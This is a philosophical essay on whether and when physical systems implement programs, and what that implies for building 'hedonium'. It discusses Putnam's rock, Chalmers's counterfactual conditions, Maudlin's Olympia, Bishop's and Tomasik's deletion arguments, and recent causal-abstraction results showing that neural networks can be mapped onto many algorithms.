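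The requirement that each part have its own region of space is essential, because without it any system that runs the plain four-state machine would also run the two-wire version. We could define "first wire low" as "in A or B" and "second wire low" as "in A or C". The rock's two "wires" would then follow the rules perfectly, though they would only be two ways of sorting the states of the whole rock. Sprevak makes the same point with prime numbers. If low is 0 and high is 1, we can write the state of the wires as 2 to the power of the first times 3 to the power of the second. A, B, C and D become 1, 3, 2 and 6, and since each number factorises in only one way, the number carries the same information as the list. A list is therefore harder to implement physically than a number only if something physical corresponds to its separate places.

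Ordinary computers don't meet the requirement. With virtual memory, a computer moves data to wherever there is free space and keeps a pointer to its current location, so one part of the program may occupy different regions at different times. Chalmers suggests two ways to handle this. We might find a looser definition of independent parts. Or we might say that the computer runs a more complicated automaton that includes the pointers and whose parts stay in fixed locations, and then show mathematically how the original program relates to it. He doesn't work out either proposal.

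Sprevak adds cases that pointers do not explain. Different radio frequencies can carry different values through the same space. Some early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury and told them apart by their timing. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* (2014) instead proposes information-based criteria for independence.

### How fast a fake would have to grow

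The notebooks failed because the left one contained no trace of what was in the right one. The one remaining way to fake a combinatorial-state automaton is to have every part copy the contents of every other part at each step. Each combination of old states then produces a new physical state in every part, which we can label however the rule requires.

Chalmers works out what this would take for an automaton with three parts. If the parts' records are *a*, *b* and *c* when the input *I* arrives, each part's new record is *abcI*. Even without counting the input, each record triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, times its original length.

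In general, if a fake has *n* parts with *k* possible values each, then each part needs *k*^*n* possible values after one step and *k* to the power *n*² after two. The space needed to store *k*^*m* values is proportional to *m*, so the system grows by a factor of *n* at every step. If each part began as a single atom, each part of a three-part fake would need more atoms after 168 steps than the roughly 10^80 in the observable universe. In a fake with a billion parts, each part would exceed that number after nine steps.

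That last figure assumes every part depends on every other. In a real processor, a part usually depends on only a few others, so its record would grow more slowly. But if each part depended on just three, its record would still triple at every step, and processors take billions of steps a second.

In practice, this excludes rocks, walls, pails of water and notebooks from running any complex automaton of this kind. A system that runs one must have parts that affect one another in the required way. Chalmers rules out Searle's wall because he thinks its molecules would almost certainly not have followed WordStar's rules if they had started in a different arrangement.

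A fake is still logically possible, because in a universe with unlimited room, a system that tripled at every step would satisfy the definition. Chalmers considers accepting this, since a system that large might contain every computation, just as Borges's imaginary library contains every possible book. But he thinks it lacks the right causal structure, and that his definition therefore needs a further clause. That clause might, for example, require the same mechanism to produce every instance of a given transition, whereas a fake relies on a huge number of unrelated cases. He left the exact wording as an open problem.

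The open problem matters less for hedonium than for the definition of computation, because probes converting a galaxy will not encounter a rock that triples in size billions of times a second. The problem would matter more if computation produced minds by logical necessity, since even a physically impossible rock would then need to have a mind. If the link between computation and experience is only a law of our universe, we can't learn anything about minds in our universe from such a rock.

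### Objections to the repaired account

Chalmers defended the same approach in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which was the focus of a debate in 2012. The main idea is that a system runs a program when its physical states cause one another in the pattern that the program's rules specify. He held that we can translate any other kind of program into a combinatorial-state automaton and then apply his definition, and that the details of the translation matter little.

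Sprevak thinks the translation loses a great deal. A Turing machine, for example, consists of a head that follows instructions and a tape that stores data. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, the head has to move past all the squares in between. In the translated version, the head and the tape are entries in one long list, and any entry can depend directly on any other. So two machines that work in quite different ways might satisfy the same description. We could add rules to restore what was lost, but other kinds of computer would need different, incompatible ones.

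This is a good objection to a general theory of implementation, but it still leaves the rock ruled out. Excluding the rock requires only necessary conditions, and Sprevak himself calls Chalmers's conditions plausible as *necessary* conditions. The objection is more troubling for someone choosing a design. If bliss depends on how a program works, and not just on which values follow which, a list of parts and a rule might leave out something that matters.

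Sprevak also tries to show directly that the rock still qualifies. He picks out several neighbouring regions inside it. Each region is an open system, so by Putnam's theorem each goes through the states of any automaton we like. We then use a suitable mapping to treat whatever crosses the borders between regions as inputs and outputs. The rock now has parts in separate places whose states seem to depend on one another as the rule requires.

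This construction matches only a single run. Sprevak says it is not hard to extend it to cases that did not happen, but he does not show how, and the growth argument suggests that it is very hard. The extension would require each region to end up in a different state for every combination of states its neighbours might have been in, at every step, and a region of fixed size would soon run out of states. Chalmers's reasoning assumes, however, that a region's size limits how much information it can store. If a small piece of rock could reliably store unlimited information in some continuous quantity, the fake would not need to grow.

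According to Shagrir, Scheutz thought the more important question was which physical states we may group together. Scheutz argued that with no limits on grouping, even a simple, finite system might count as running an infinite computation. The dispute continues. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* asks whether combinatorial-state automata stop the triviality arguments or whether stronger versions could arise.

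### Counting the programs that remain

We can also count how many machines the counterfactual condition rules out. The toy machine's table has eight entries, each of which can be any of four states, so there are 4^8, or 65,536, possible tables of that size. Suppose a device has exactly four physical states and two possible input conditions. Its physics fixes which state follows each state under each input. We can name the states in 24 ways and the inputs in two, so the device runs at most 48 of the 65,536 machines, or about 0.07%. With ten states instead of four, the share falls to about one in 14 trillion.

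On the simple mapping account, by contrast, we could match the device's behaviour on one suitable run to a great many of those tables. The 48 that remain differ only in the names of their states and inputs, which should not matter to a functionalist. Someone who wants each device to run exactly one program will still be dissatisfied, because the device may also run machines with fewer states.

However, this count compares a device only with machines that have as many states as it does, and a rock has far more than four. Even if the rock runs only a tiny share of the machines its own size, it can still run every four-state machine that has no inputs, given a clock and a dial. So the counting argument alone does not show that the rock fails to run a small blissful program. To show that, we also need the program to have separate parts.

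### What a hedonium design would need

If we accept Chalmers's account, a processor can run a complex program made of interacting parts, but a rock does not. Converting matter into hedonium is then no longer pointless on the grounds that rocks already run every program. Shagrir criticises the account in other ways but agrees that very few physical systems run a complex combinatorial-state automaton. He argues, however, that one system could run several at once.

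Sealing the hardware off from the world causes no special difficulty. Chalmers discusses people who are blind, deaf and paralysed but clearly still have minds. Their brains would respond to stimulation of the visual cortex, and the parts of their brains keep affecting one another even without it. A sealed block of blissful hardware could also qualify, because a combinatorial-state automaton can have a complex structure without inputs.

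A recording of a blissful computer would not qualify. It might show every part in the right state at the right time, but changing one part in one frame would have no effect on the next frame. A single lookup table that replaced the whole program would not qualify either, since it has no parts that correspond to the program's parts. But the condition does not restrict what happens inside each part. If the AI replaced one part with a small lookup table and kept all of that part's connections to the others, the system would still run the same automaton.

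A lookup table that counts as the inside of a single part in a coarse description of a program might replace a thousand interacting parts in a finer one. We can use Chalmers's definition to determine whether a machine runs a given automaton, but not which automaton is the blissful one, so a plan to make hedonium would also have to specify how finely to divide the program.

It would also need some machinery that looks wasteful. A machine that repeats the same bliss forever must be able to respond correctly from states it will never enter, so cutting a connection it never uses could mean it no longer runs the program. Chalmers notes that the philosopher Tim Maudlin doubted that blocking such a connection could change what a system feels.

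## Can parts that never operate make a difference to bliss?

Suppose two copies of the toy machine's circuit run side by side for an hour with the input held at 1, one intact and the other missing the part that would respond to a 0. No 0 ever arrives, and every voltage in one copy matches a voltage in the other. Under the counterfactual condition, only the intact copy runs the toy machine. If the toy machine were a blissful program, a computational functionalist would therefore have a reason to credit the intact copy with bliss that didn't apply to the other. Yet bliss seems to be something that happens, and the same things happen in both copies.

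Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, developed this worry into an argument that no computational theory of consciousness can be right. Klein (2018), in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, points out that the argument does not depend on the claim that rocks run programs. Maudlin takes it for granted that a requirement about counterfactuals rules that claim out. His argument is therefore a problem for anyone who accepts Chalmers's answer to Putnam. Dropping the requirement would not solve the problem, because rocks would then count as running programs again.

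### Maudlin's lazy machine

Maudlin asks how little a machine could do while still running a given program. He is not trying to show that strange materials can't feel. He admits to an intuition that windmills and old beer cans can't be conscious, but he gives it no weight because he finds it just as mysterious that neurons produce toothaches. He requires the machine's states to be real physical states and the transitions between them to involve physical activity. A rock doesn't change state in this sense merely because it sat on a table from 12:00 to 12:01 and then from 12:01 to 12:02.

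Maudlin begins with an ordinary machine called Klara, which runs the program in question. Klara can be made of anything, but he imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Klara moves among the troughs, checks whether each is full, and fills or drains it as the program requires.

If we know the program and what is on the tape, we can work out in advance which troughs Klara will visit and what it will do at each. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in that order. Where Klara would return to an earlier trough, he adds a second trough to the row and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same amount of water. An arm moving from left to right can now replace Klara, filling some troughs with a hose and knocking the plugs out of others. But the arm would do the same things whatever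 the troughs held, so it is not running the program.

To fix this, Maudlin adds a float to each trough and a latch that the arm releases as it passes. The float already sits at the water level we predicted, so it stays still on the expected run. A chain connects the float to a wooden wedge that jams the gears of a complete copy of Klara, frozen in the state the program should have reached by then. If the water level is wrong, the float moves and pulls out the wedge. That copy takes over, and another chain stops the arm. One more copy is set to carry on when the arm reaches the end of the row, so a run that visits a billion troughs needs a billion and one copies. Maudlin calls the assembly Olympia, after the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*.

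We can build a small Olympia for the toy machine. A pointer moves past six marks, labelled A, B, C, A, B, C, and a sensor checks the input at each one. Each mark has a spare two-wire circuit already set to its letter. If the input is 0, the sensor stops the pointer and switches on that mark's spare, which reads the 0 and goes to D. If the pointer gets past the last mark, a seventh circuit, set to A, takes over. We count the assembly as being in A when the pointer is at an A or a working spare is in A, and likewise for the other letters. Under this rule, the assembly follows the toy machine's table for any input. While the pointer is passing the marks and the input stays at 1, all seven circuits are idle.

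Maudlin's example of an experience is a toothache. With bliss in its place, his argument goes like this:

1. Any machine that runs the blissful program on this tape feels bliss while it does so.
2. Olympia runs the program on this tape, so Olympia feels bliss.
3. Nothing feels bliss unless it performs some nontrivial computation. The arm without the copies of Klara performs none, so it feels nothing.
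4. The same physical activity goes on whether or not the copies are connected.
5. Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences over that period.

Steps 4 and 5 imply that the arm feels whatever Olympia feels, which contradicts steps 2 and 3. Maudlin calls step 5 the supervenience thesis, and the rest of the argument depends largely on whether we should believe it.

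Maudlin also describes two much smaller changes, in case removing a solar system's worth of clockwork seems bound to change the physical activity somehow. In one, we hang a thin piece of metal between the frozen gear teeth of each copy. The metal touches nothing, but the gears would jam against it if the wedge ever came out. In the other, the chains slowly rust until they would snap if a float pulled on them. Either change stops the copies from supporting the right counterfactuals. A computational functionalist would then have to say that the experience disappears, even though every float, gear and drop of water behaves as it did before.

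### Which step to give up

Computational functionalism does not strictly include step 3, because it leaves open whether something other than the right program might also be enough for bliss. So a functionalist could say that the arm feels bliss. But then a hose moving past some troughs would feel bliss without responding to anything, and the elaborate program would not help explain why. Maudlin thinks this would "tear the guts out" of the idea that minds come from complex computation.

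Someone might reject step 4 by arguing that a process is partly defined by what it would have done. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine. If we remove some pins that the ball never touches, the ball still rolls down the same path, and a physicist would explain the path in the same way. A different push would now send the ball somewhere else, but that doesn't make the original roll a different physical process. This seems right, because if we could include anything we liked in the definition of physical activity, even someone who believed in immaterial souls could say that every difference between souls was a difference in physical activity.

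The supervenience thesis is easier to doubt, because some facts about a system depend on parts that never operate. For example, whether a house is protected from an electrical fault depends on its fuse, even if the fuse never blows. The causal role of pleasure includes what it would lead to in various circumstances, so functionalists might say that pleasure can depend on such parts too. Maudlin grants that intelligence and understanding seem to depend on what a system could do. But toothaches happen at particular times, and he thinks they must depend on what is physically happening then.

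He supports this with an imaginary brain scan. Suppose researchers record every neuron in someone's brain during two episodes, and the same neurons fire in the same pattern both times. After the first episode, somebody cuts a connection between neurons that stay silent in both. The researchers would conclude that the person had the same experience twice, but a computational functionalist would have to allow that the person might have been unconscious the second time.

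That verdict is hard to accept, but no ordinary experiment could refute it. We find out what people feel mainly by asking them, and if all the neurons fire the same way, the person will say the same thing. Anaesthesia does not settle the matter either. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reports Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking neurons that would otherwise have fired, not ones that would have stayed silent anyway. This is what we would expect if experience depended on activity. But a drug that changes what the brain does also changes what it could do, so its effects fit the other view as well.

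At least one well-known theory, integrated information theory, conflicts with Maudlin's premise. It measures consciousness by how a system's parts causally constrain one another, and inactive parts count. But the theory may not help advocates of hedonium, because some of its proponents deny that conventional digital computers can be conscious, whatever program they run. According to the theory, consciousness depends on the physical connections in the hardware, and in an ordinary computer everything passes through a few serial components.

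A functionalist can also deny that Olympia runs the right computation. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, objects that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. This distinction leaves room for a computational theory of consciousness, but the functionalist still has to explain what makes the arm's trip past the troughs a different computation from Klara's.

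Chalmers's requirement of separate parts suggests that Olympia, as Maudlin built it, doesn't run the blissful program if we describe that program gear by gear. Klara has many gears that move one another, and Olympia has no corresponding set of interacting parts while its arm is moving. A builder might give every gear its own arm and add sensors that release a Klara whenever the arms get out of step. But the sensors would have to keep checking the arms against one another, and it isn't clear that the resulting machine would still do little enough for Maudlin's argument.

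Maudlin ends up close to this position. He allows that a program may be necessary for consciousness, but adds that its structure must be "supported directly by the nature of physical activity in the system". He thinks this means giving up the purely computational view, since a program's table does not specify which parts are active. But his argument does not rule out a conscious machine, such as a brain made of silicon or water pipes.

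*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, by Campero and colleagues, classifies the problem in a similar way. It sorts fourteen challenges to digital consciousness by the level of description they concern and by how much they rule out. It groups the worry about counterfactuals with the triviality arguments, at the level of physical implementation, and gives it the lowest of three degrees of force, because it counts against computational functionalism without directly ruling out consciousness in a digital system. Likewise, the worry would leave hedonium possible but would mean that a program alone was not enough to specify how to make it.

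### Deleting what the program never uses

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaches a more radical conclusion with a simpler machine. He borrows the method from one of Chalmers's own arguments, in which surgeons replace a brain with silicon chips one neuron at a time. Chalmers thought it implausible that experience would fade along the way if the functional organisation stayed the same. In Bishop's version, a robot called R1 runs a program that Chalmers would accept as sufficient for experience. It looks at a red square and reports its colour throughout. We delete the branches of the program that the robot doesn't take, one at a time, until we get R2, which can only go through one fixed sequence of states.

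If R1 sees red and R2 sees nothing, then the experience must change somewhere along the series. But each robot differs from the one before it only in lacking some states that neither ever enters. Bishop finds it implausible that this could change the experience, and he concludes that R2 has the same experience as R1. One could reply that the red fades a little with each deletion. This avoids a sudden loss of experience, but it still requires unused states to make some difference.

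We can try this on the toy machine by removing D and the input line. On input 1, the second wire of the two-wire circuit goes high whenever the wires match, as they do in A (both low) and D (both high). Let's suppose that one component detects "both low" and another detects "both high". With the input held at 1 the machine never reaches D, so we can remove the component that detects "both high", and the circuit will go on cycling through A, B and C. The component never detected anything during the run, so removing it is a fair example of what Bishop has in mind. (In a real circuit it would still have held a steady low voltage for its neighbour to read, and we would have to supply that some other way. Olympia's gears don't even touch.)

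Unlike the parts that never operate, the input line delivers a 1 at every step, and what the circuit does depends on that 1. If we cut the line and build the 1 into the circuit, we change something that was working all along. Bishop says he makes his deletions by replacing a transition that branches on the input with one that doesn't, so his deletions seem to involve this kind of change too. He therefore can't simply say that he has removed only idle parts.

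Bishop's reply to Chalmers might help here. Chalmers objected that R2 is insensitive to its input and "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop asks us to imagine that R1's frame store, the memory that holds the current camera image, gets stuck on a red square. R1 is now insensitive too, and reports red whatever we show it. But its program is the same and reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should also be the same, like a hallucination of red.

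This is convincing about the camera, but it doesn't show that we can delete the branches. The damaged robot still runs its whole program, and if the numbers in the frame store changed to those for a blue square, it would report blue. Chalmers can accept that such a robot still sees red, since he says much the same about people who receive no sensory input. R2 has also lost its internal sensitivity, and we can't learn from the stuck frame store whether that loss matters.

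Bishop also draws a wider conclusion than his deletions support. He thinks that if R2 has experiences, then so does any open system, by the same reasoning as in *Dancing with Pixies*. But the stripped toy circuit still has two wires that affect each other at every step, and Putnam's rock contains nothing like that. To turn the circuit into the rock, we would have to replace working parts as well as delete unused ones. Maudlin's argument is stronger in this respect, because he replaces the working parts and then adds idle ones to restore the counterfactuals.

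Chrisley (2006), in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, takes Bishop's argument to imply that a functionalist who relies on counterfactuals cannot be a physicalist, since two states could then feel different while differing only in non-physical ways. Chrisley rejects this charge. It does seem too strong, because a circuit with a severed wire differs physically from an intact one. But the functionalist still has to explain why a physical difference should matter to an experience when it has no effect on anything that happens during that experience.

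### Programs R, R′ and R″

Brian Tomasik shares Bishop's concern and gives a version of it for ordinary software on his website, Reducing Suffering. His example starts with a complex program, R, which is conscious by Chalmers's standards and runs on a known input, X. Because we know X, we know every value R will store as it runs, and we can write those values into the code in advance. This gives us a new program, R′. Many of its "if" statements now always go the same way, so we can remove the branches it never takes, which gives us R″. On input X, R″ performs roughly the same operations as R, minus some overhead, yet Chalmers's view suggests that R″ is less conscious.

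In the toy machine, R reads the input and goes to D if it is 0. R′ replaces the instruction to read the input with a 1. R″ also removes D and the check for a 0, so the program can only go from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. Tomasik notes that some processors start work on several branches before determining which one is needed, then discard the unused results. On such a processor, R's unused branches would not be completely idle.

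Optimising compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, already do this kind of thing automatically. They can calculate fixed values ahead of time and remove code that can't affect the output. If a blissful program has no inputs, a sufficiently thorough compiler could calculate all its results in advance and store them as a list. If the program has no outputs either, the compiler could delete it altogether. The deletion would meet the compiler's specification, which doesn't require it to preserve a program's feelings.

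Tomasik avoids the puzzle by denying that consciousness is a deep fact about the world. He thinks we attribute it to physical systems, and that we can do so by degrees. He proposes to consider every interpretation of a system as running some program, multiply each program's value by a weight for how good the interpretation is, and add up the results. The weight depends partly on whether the system would have followed the program's other branches. In his example, a program has Santa Claus visit New York if the wind is blowing in London, and has the Earth orbit the Sun otherwise. On a calm day, the Earth's motion matches the program. But Santa would not have visited on a windy day, so this interpretation gets a low weight.

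On this approach, R″ can count for slightly less than R even though no feeling has been lost. This removes the mystery but creates a problem for anyone who wants to make hedonium. How much bliss a stripped-down design contains would depend partly on how we set the weights, and two civilisations with different weights could disagree about whether converting the same galaxy had been worthwhile.

### Why would an idle part matter?

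Chalmers's main answer is the one he gave about the wind-up toy, that cognition requires "at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way". This is plausible for cognition, since we wouldn't say that someone understood arithmetic if they could only ever say "twelve". But for a toothache or a moment of bliss, the answer just repeats the counterfactual condition and gives no reason why feelings should depend on unused possibilities. Chalmers acknowledged in a footnote that Maudlin's argument needed a separate in-depth treatment.

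Klein (2008) argues in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* that the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. On this account, a system does not need extra structure to handle inputs that never arrive, so it can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on others. The toy circuit without D still runs the toy machine on an input of 1. Its wires change voltage because of how they are disposed to respond to each other, and removing an unused component elsewhere does not change those dispositions.

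This keeps the useful part of the counterfactual condition. The rock's interval states are not disposed to produce one another, so the rock still doesn't count as running the program. Klein's account also explains why the difference should matter, because the dispositions belong to parts that are active at the time.

It also helps that a run can exercise far more of each part's dispositions than of the whole program's. Suppose a program has a thousand parts with two possible values each, and each part responds to three others. The program has about 10^301 possible states, and a run could reach only a tiny fraction of them. But each part has only eight combinations to respond to. A processor can take hundreds of millions of steps in a tenth of a second, so most parts might well receive all eight combinations during a single brief feeling, which would leave very little of what they are disposed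 to do unexercised.

Gary Bartlett argued in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* (2012) that Klein fails to rescue computational theories from Maudlin and Bishop. One obvious objection concerns the inside of a part. We could replace one of the circuit's components with a miniature Olympia, a device that outputs a prepared list of voltages while a real component waits, switched off, to take over if anything unexpected happens. From the outside, the new component would be disposed to respond just as the old one was. Klein could reply that it has the wrong intrinsic properties, but he would then need to say how far inside a component we have to look, and a program's table doesn't specify that.

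### Full program, stripped loop or recording

A builder who wants the most bliss from a given amount of matter has a strong reason to remove the branches that a loop with a fixed input never uses. The builder might stop at this stripped loop, whose remaining parts still drive one another, or save even more matter by storing the sequence of states and playing it back.

For the toy machine, a recording could consist of two separate players. One repeats low, low, high on the first wire, and the other repeats low, high, low on the second. Together they produce A, B, C over and over. Maudlin discusses another recording, from a story by Arnold Zuboff, in which someone scatters a brain's neurons across the universe and attaches to each one a cartridge that makes it fire at the right moments. As Maudlin says, the neurons no longer run the brain's program, since each would fire whatever the others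 did.

We can tell the designs apart by interfering with them. Suppose we force the first wire high while the machine is in A. The full circuit is now in C, so it goes to A next, and the stripped loop does the same. The recording goes to B, as it would have done anyway. If the full toy program is blissful, the three designs compare as follows:

| | Full program | Stripped loop | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
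| Goes to D if a 0 arrives | Yes | No | No |
| Wires affect each other | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blissful if every branch of the program matters | Yes | No | No |
| Blissful if only the dispositions of working parts matter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blissful if only the sequence of states matters | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the least useful to a builder, because if only the sequence of states matters, then Putnam's rock is blissful too and there is no need to build anything. The choice is therefore between the two rows above it. A functionalist who insists on every branch can still accept the stripped loop by claiming that the blissful program was the simpler one, with only A, B and C. The loop does run that program, even by Chalmers's standards. But the resources saved by removing the other branches aren't evidence that the simpler program produces bliss.

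The two views would also require different maintenance of the finished hardware. If only the parts that operate matter, engineers could check that the machine was still running properly using a complete record of what each part did and some tests of how it responds. If every branch matters, they would also have to maintain and test circuits that the machine will never use, because a fault in one of them could end the bliss on an entire planet without changing any voltage.

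## Can a simple mapping or a working mechanism fix which program runs?

Forcing one wire high was enough to tell the stripped loop from the recording. Researchers use much the same method to find out which algorithm a neural network runs. They change something inside the network and check whether its output changes as it should if the network runs that algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limits on the mapping, and under mild conditions, a network that solves a task passes this test for every algorithm that solves it. This is true even though the test looks much harder to fake than a trace, because it checks what the system does in situations that would not otherwise have come up.

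### Every algorithm in one network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers that depends on the list in the layer before. In one task that Sutter and colleagues used, the network receives four items in two pairs. It should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the two results.

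Suppose we suspect that certain numbers in the first layer hold the result for the first pair. We run the network on an input in which both pairs match, and then on one in which the first pair doesn't. We then repeat the first run, but replace those numbers with the ones from the second run. If we were right, the answer should change from yes to no. Researchers make this swap for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same change.

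Networks tend to spread each piece of information over many numbers, so researchers first translate a whole layer into new variables, make the swap there and translate back. The translation has to be reversible, but the general definition doesn't require it to be simple. The theorem states that some translation produces a perfect score for any given algorithm if five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
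2. Different inputs always put every layer into different states.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition makes each layer work like Chalmers's notebook. No two inputs share a state, so we can sort the states in whatever way an algorithm requires. The third condition ensures that some state always gives the desired answer after a swap, and we choose the translation so that the swap leads to that state. The fifth condition limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. The theorem therefore revives Putnam's threat of behaviourism, even for a test that examines the system's internal states.

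Sutter and colleagues also trained translations to see whether such mappings can be found in practice. On the task with two pairs, they used a small three-layer network. Linear translations, which in effect rotate the list of numbers, scored much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. More complex translations scored close to perfect in every layer. Even an untrained network with random weights scored over 80%.

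The same held for language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The two smallest models never learned to do this, yet with a complex translation, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. The largest model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex translation scored almost perfectly from the start, presumably because the translation itself had learned the task.

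The trick has practical limits. One algorithm that copied the first item scored about 50% with every kind of translation, which is no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translations were too small. Scores were also low when they tested the language models on names that were not used to train the translation. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

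Chalmers could object that these translations mix a layer's numbers together before dividing them into parts, whereas he requires each part to have its own region of space. That requirement would block the theorem, but it would also exclude cases we want to keep. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes earlier work on a network that had learned the task with two pairs. The researchers couldn't match the algorithm's two checks to separate groups of units, but they found the checks after rotating one layer. If we insist on separate regions, the network doesn't run the algorithm that best explains its success, but if we allow any translation, it runs every algorithm that gives the same answers.

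### Keeping the permissive definition

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but are inclined to keep the permissive definition anyway. In principle, someone who knew one of these strange translations could use it to control the network, by setting the first check to "match" and getting the predicted answer. They think our sense that the network isn't *really* running the algorithm comes from our standards for a good explanation.

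Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can do the task with shapes and smiling faces. If the child has learned to check each pair and compare the results, we should expect success with arrows too. A translation that works only on familiar cases gives us no reason to expect success on new ones, as the failure with new names illustrates. They think the right limits on the mapping will probably vary with the kind of system and what we want to explain.

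This policy is sensible for scientists but gives little help to someone building hedonium, because whether a machine feels bliss can't depend on what an observer wants to predict. If the permissive definition determines experience, a network that solves a problem has every experience that any method of solving it would produce. If only some implementations produce experience, we need a limit on what counts that doesn't depend on our interests.

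Allowing only linear translations is not a strict enough limit, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They add one unit that records whether the subject of the sentence is masculine or feminine, and connect it to nothing downstream. They then choose a variable that mixes this idle unit with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Copying the mixture from a sentence about a woman into one about a man also pushes the verb towards the plural. The model therefore appears to contain a rule that women take "are", though the gender unit has never affected a verb.

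The same team found features like this in real models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient. For hedonium, this means an engineer could change a block's internal states, see exactly the responses expected from the blissful program, and still have found a program that the block runs only under a contrived mapping.

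### Does the mapping do the computing?

A more direct way to limit mappings is to ask how much of the computing they do themselves. David Manheim, in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that the whole numbers would serve as well as Putnam's rock if we paired 1 with the program's first state, 2 with its second, and so on. Like Copeland, Manheim objects that somebody has to run the program elsewhere to produce the pairing, so the computing happens there and not in the rock. He contrasts such mappings with the translations computer scientists use to turn one problem into another, which are simple compared with the problems themselves.

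Commenters replied, much as Bishop had replied to Hofstadter, that nobody needs to write the mapping down, since brains were conscious long before anyone tried to map their states. But we can restate Manheim's point without mentioning anyone who draws up the mapping. The length of the shortest rule that turns physical states into program states, and the number of steps it takes to apply, are mathematical facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar proposal by Millhouse, which favours mappings that minimise the length of the shortest program for converting the physical description into the computational one.

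One commenter suggested a related test for a sandstorm that supposedly runs the mind of someone meditating. We compare the shortest program that prints a record of the meditator's nervous system with the shortest program that does so when given a record of the sand. If the second is hardly any shorter, the sand contributes almost nothing. The commenter reasonably worried that the result might depend on how we write down the two records.

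For the toy machine's circuit, the rule is short, something like "below one volt is low", and it works on either input for as long as the circuit lasts. We can find the circuit's state by reading its voltages. For a rock with a wristwatch, we would need a rule that turns the number of ticks into a state. If the program never repeats itself, this rule generally has to contain the program and run it, so we would have to work through a billion steps to find which state to assign to the billionth tick.

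Requiring a simple mapping works less well for hedonium, which is usually supposed to repeat itself. With its input held at 1, the toy machine cycles through three states, so a wristwatch can be mapped onto it by dividing the number of ticks by three and taking the remainder. That rule is no more complicated than the one about voltages. A longer loop needs a longer rule, but the rule only has to spell out one lap, and a pebble could then run a trillion more with almost no added complexity. Complexity also comes in degrees, and it would be strange if adding one more line to a mapping could remove a feeling. Weighting each interpretation by its simplicity would avoid a sharp cut-off, but it would also change how we count experiences.

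### Labels fixed in advance

Scheutz tried to give a rock labels that Copeland would have to accept as honest, ones that nobody had added after the event and that settled what the rock would otherwise have done. He used a version of Putnam's trick for automata with inputs. He treats the surface of an object as its source of inputs and the inside as the machine. The surface, like the interior, is never in the same state twice. If the toy machine is due to receive 1, 0, 1, we label a rock like this:

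| Interval | Surface state | Read as input | Interior state | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i1 | 1 | s1 | A |
| 2 | i2 | 0 | s2 | B |
| 3 | i3 | 1 | s3 | D |
| 4 | – | – | s4 | D |

Scheutz makes each interval shorter than the last, so the rock finishes within the same period however long the input is. He argues that because his recipe covers every possible input string in advance, the labels are not assigned after the event. He thinks we can't sensibly ask what would have happened otherwise, since each set of labels is defined for only one string. He adds that a real computer also stops following its program near a strong magnet.

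The first half of this is clever, because it shows that the timing of the labels is a poor test of honesty. The second half is much weaker, because the input makes no physical difference to the rock. For the inputs 1, 1, 1, we would have to relabel i2 as 1 and s3 as C, though the surface and the interior were in the same states as before. Scheutz's rock fails whenever the input differs from the one we chose, whereas a computer near a magnet fails in unusual conditions. Scheutz concluded from the example only that we still need a better theory of implementation.

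### Natural groupings

Godfrey-Smith focused on which physical states we may join with "or" and count as one state of the program. If some groupings are more natural than others, one system can be a more natural realisation of a program than another, even if both fit its table. In the toy circuit, any voltage between two low voltages is also low. The stone in the morning sun counts as in state A at temperatures T and T+3, but not at the temperatures between them.

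However, engineers use broken groupings too. Some flash memory chips store two bits in each cell as one of four levels of charge. In the usual coding, one of those bits has the same value at the lowest and highest levels and the opposite value at the two in between, which is exactly the stone's pattern. Nobody doubts that these chips store data. We could call the chip a slightly less natural realisation and the stone a much less natural one, but we would then need something other than the shape of the grouping to explain why the chip's is acceptable.

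Piccinini and the engineer Neal Anderson offer a better explanation in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). Their robust mapping account focuses on how much we could learn about the course of the computation from the exact physical state, and it has three conditions. The system's parts must have physical states for every value of every variable in the program. The system's physical steps must match the program's steps. And each physical state that counts as a given program state must be exactly as informative about the computation as the fact that the program is in that state.

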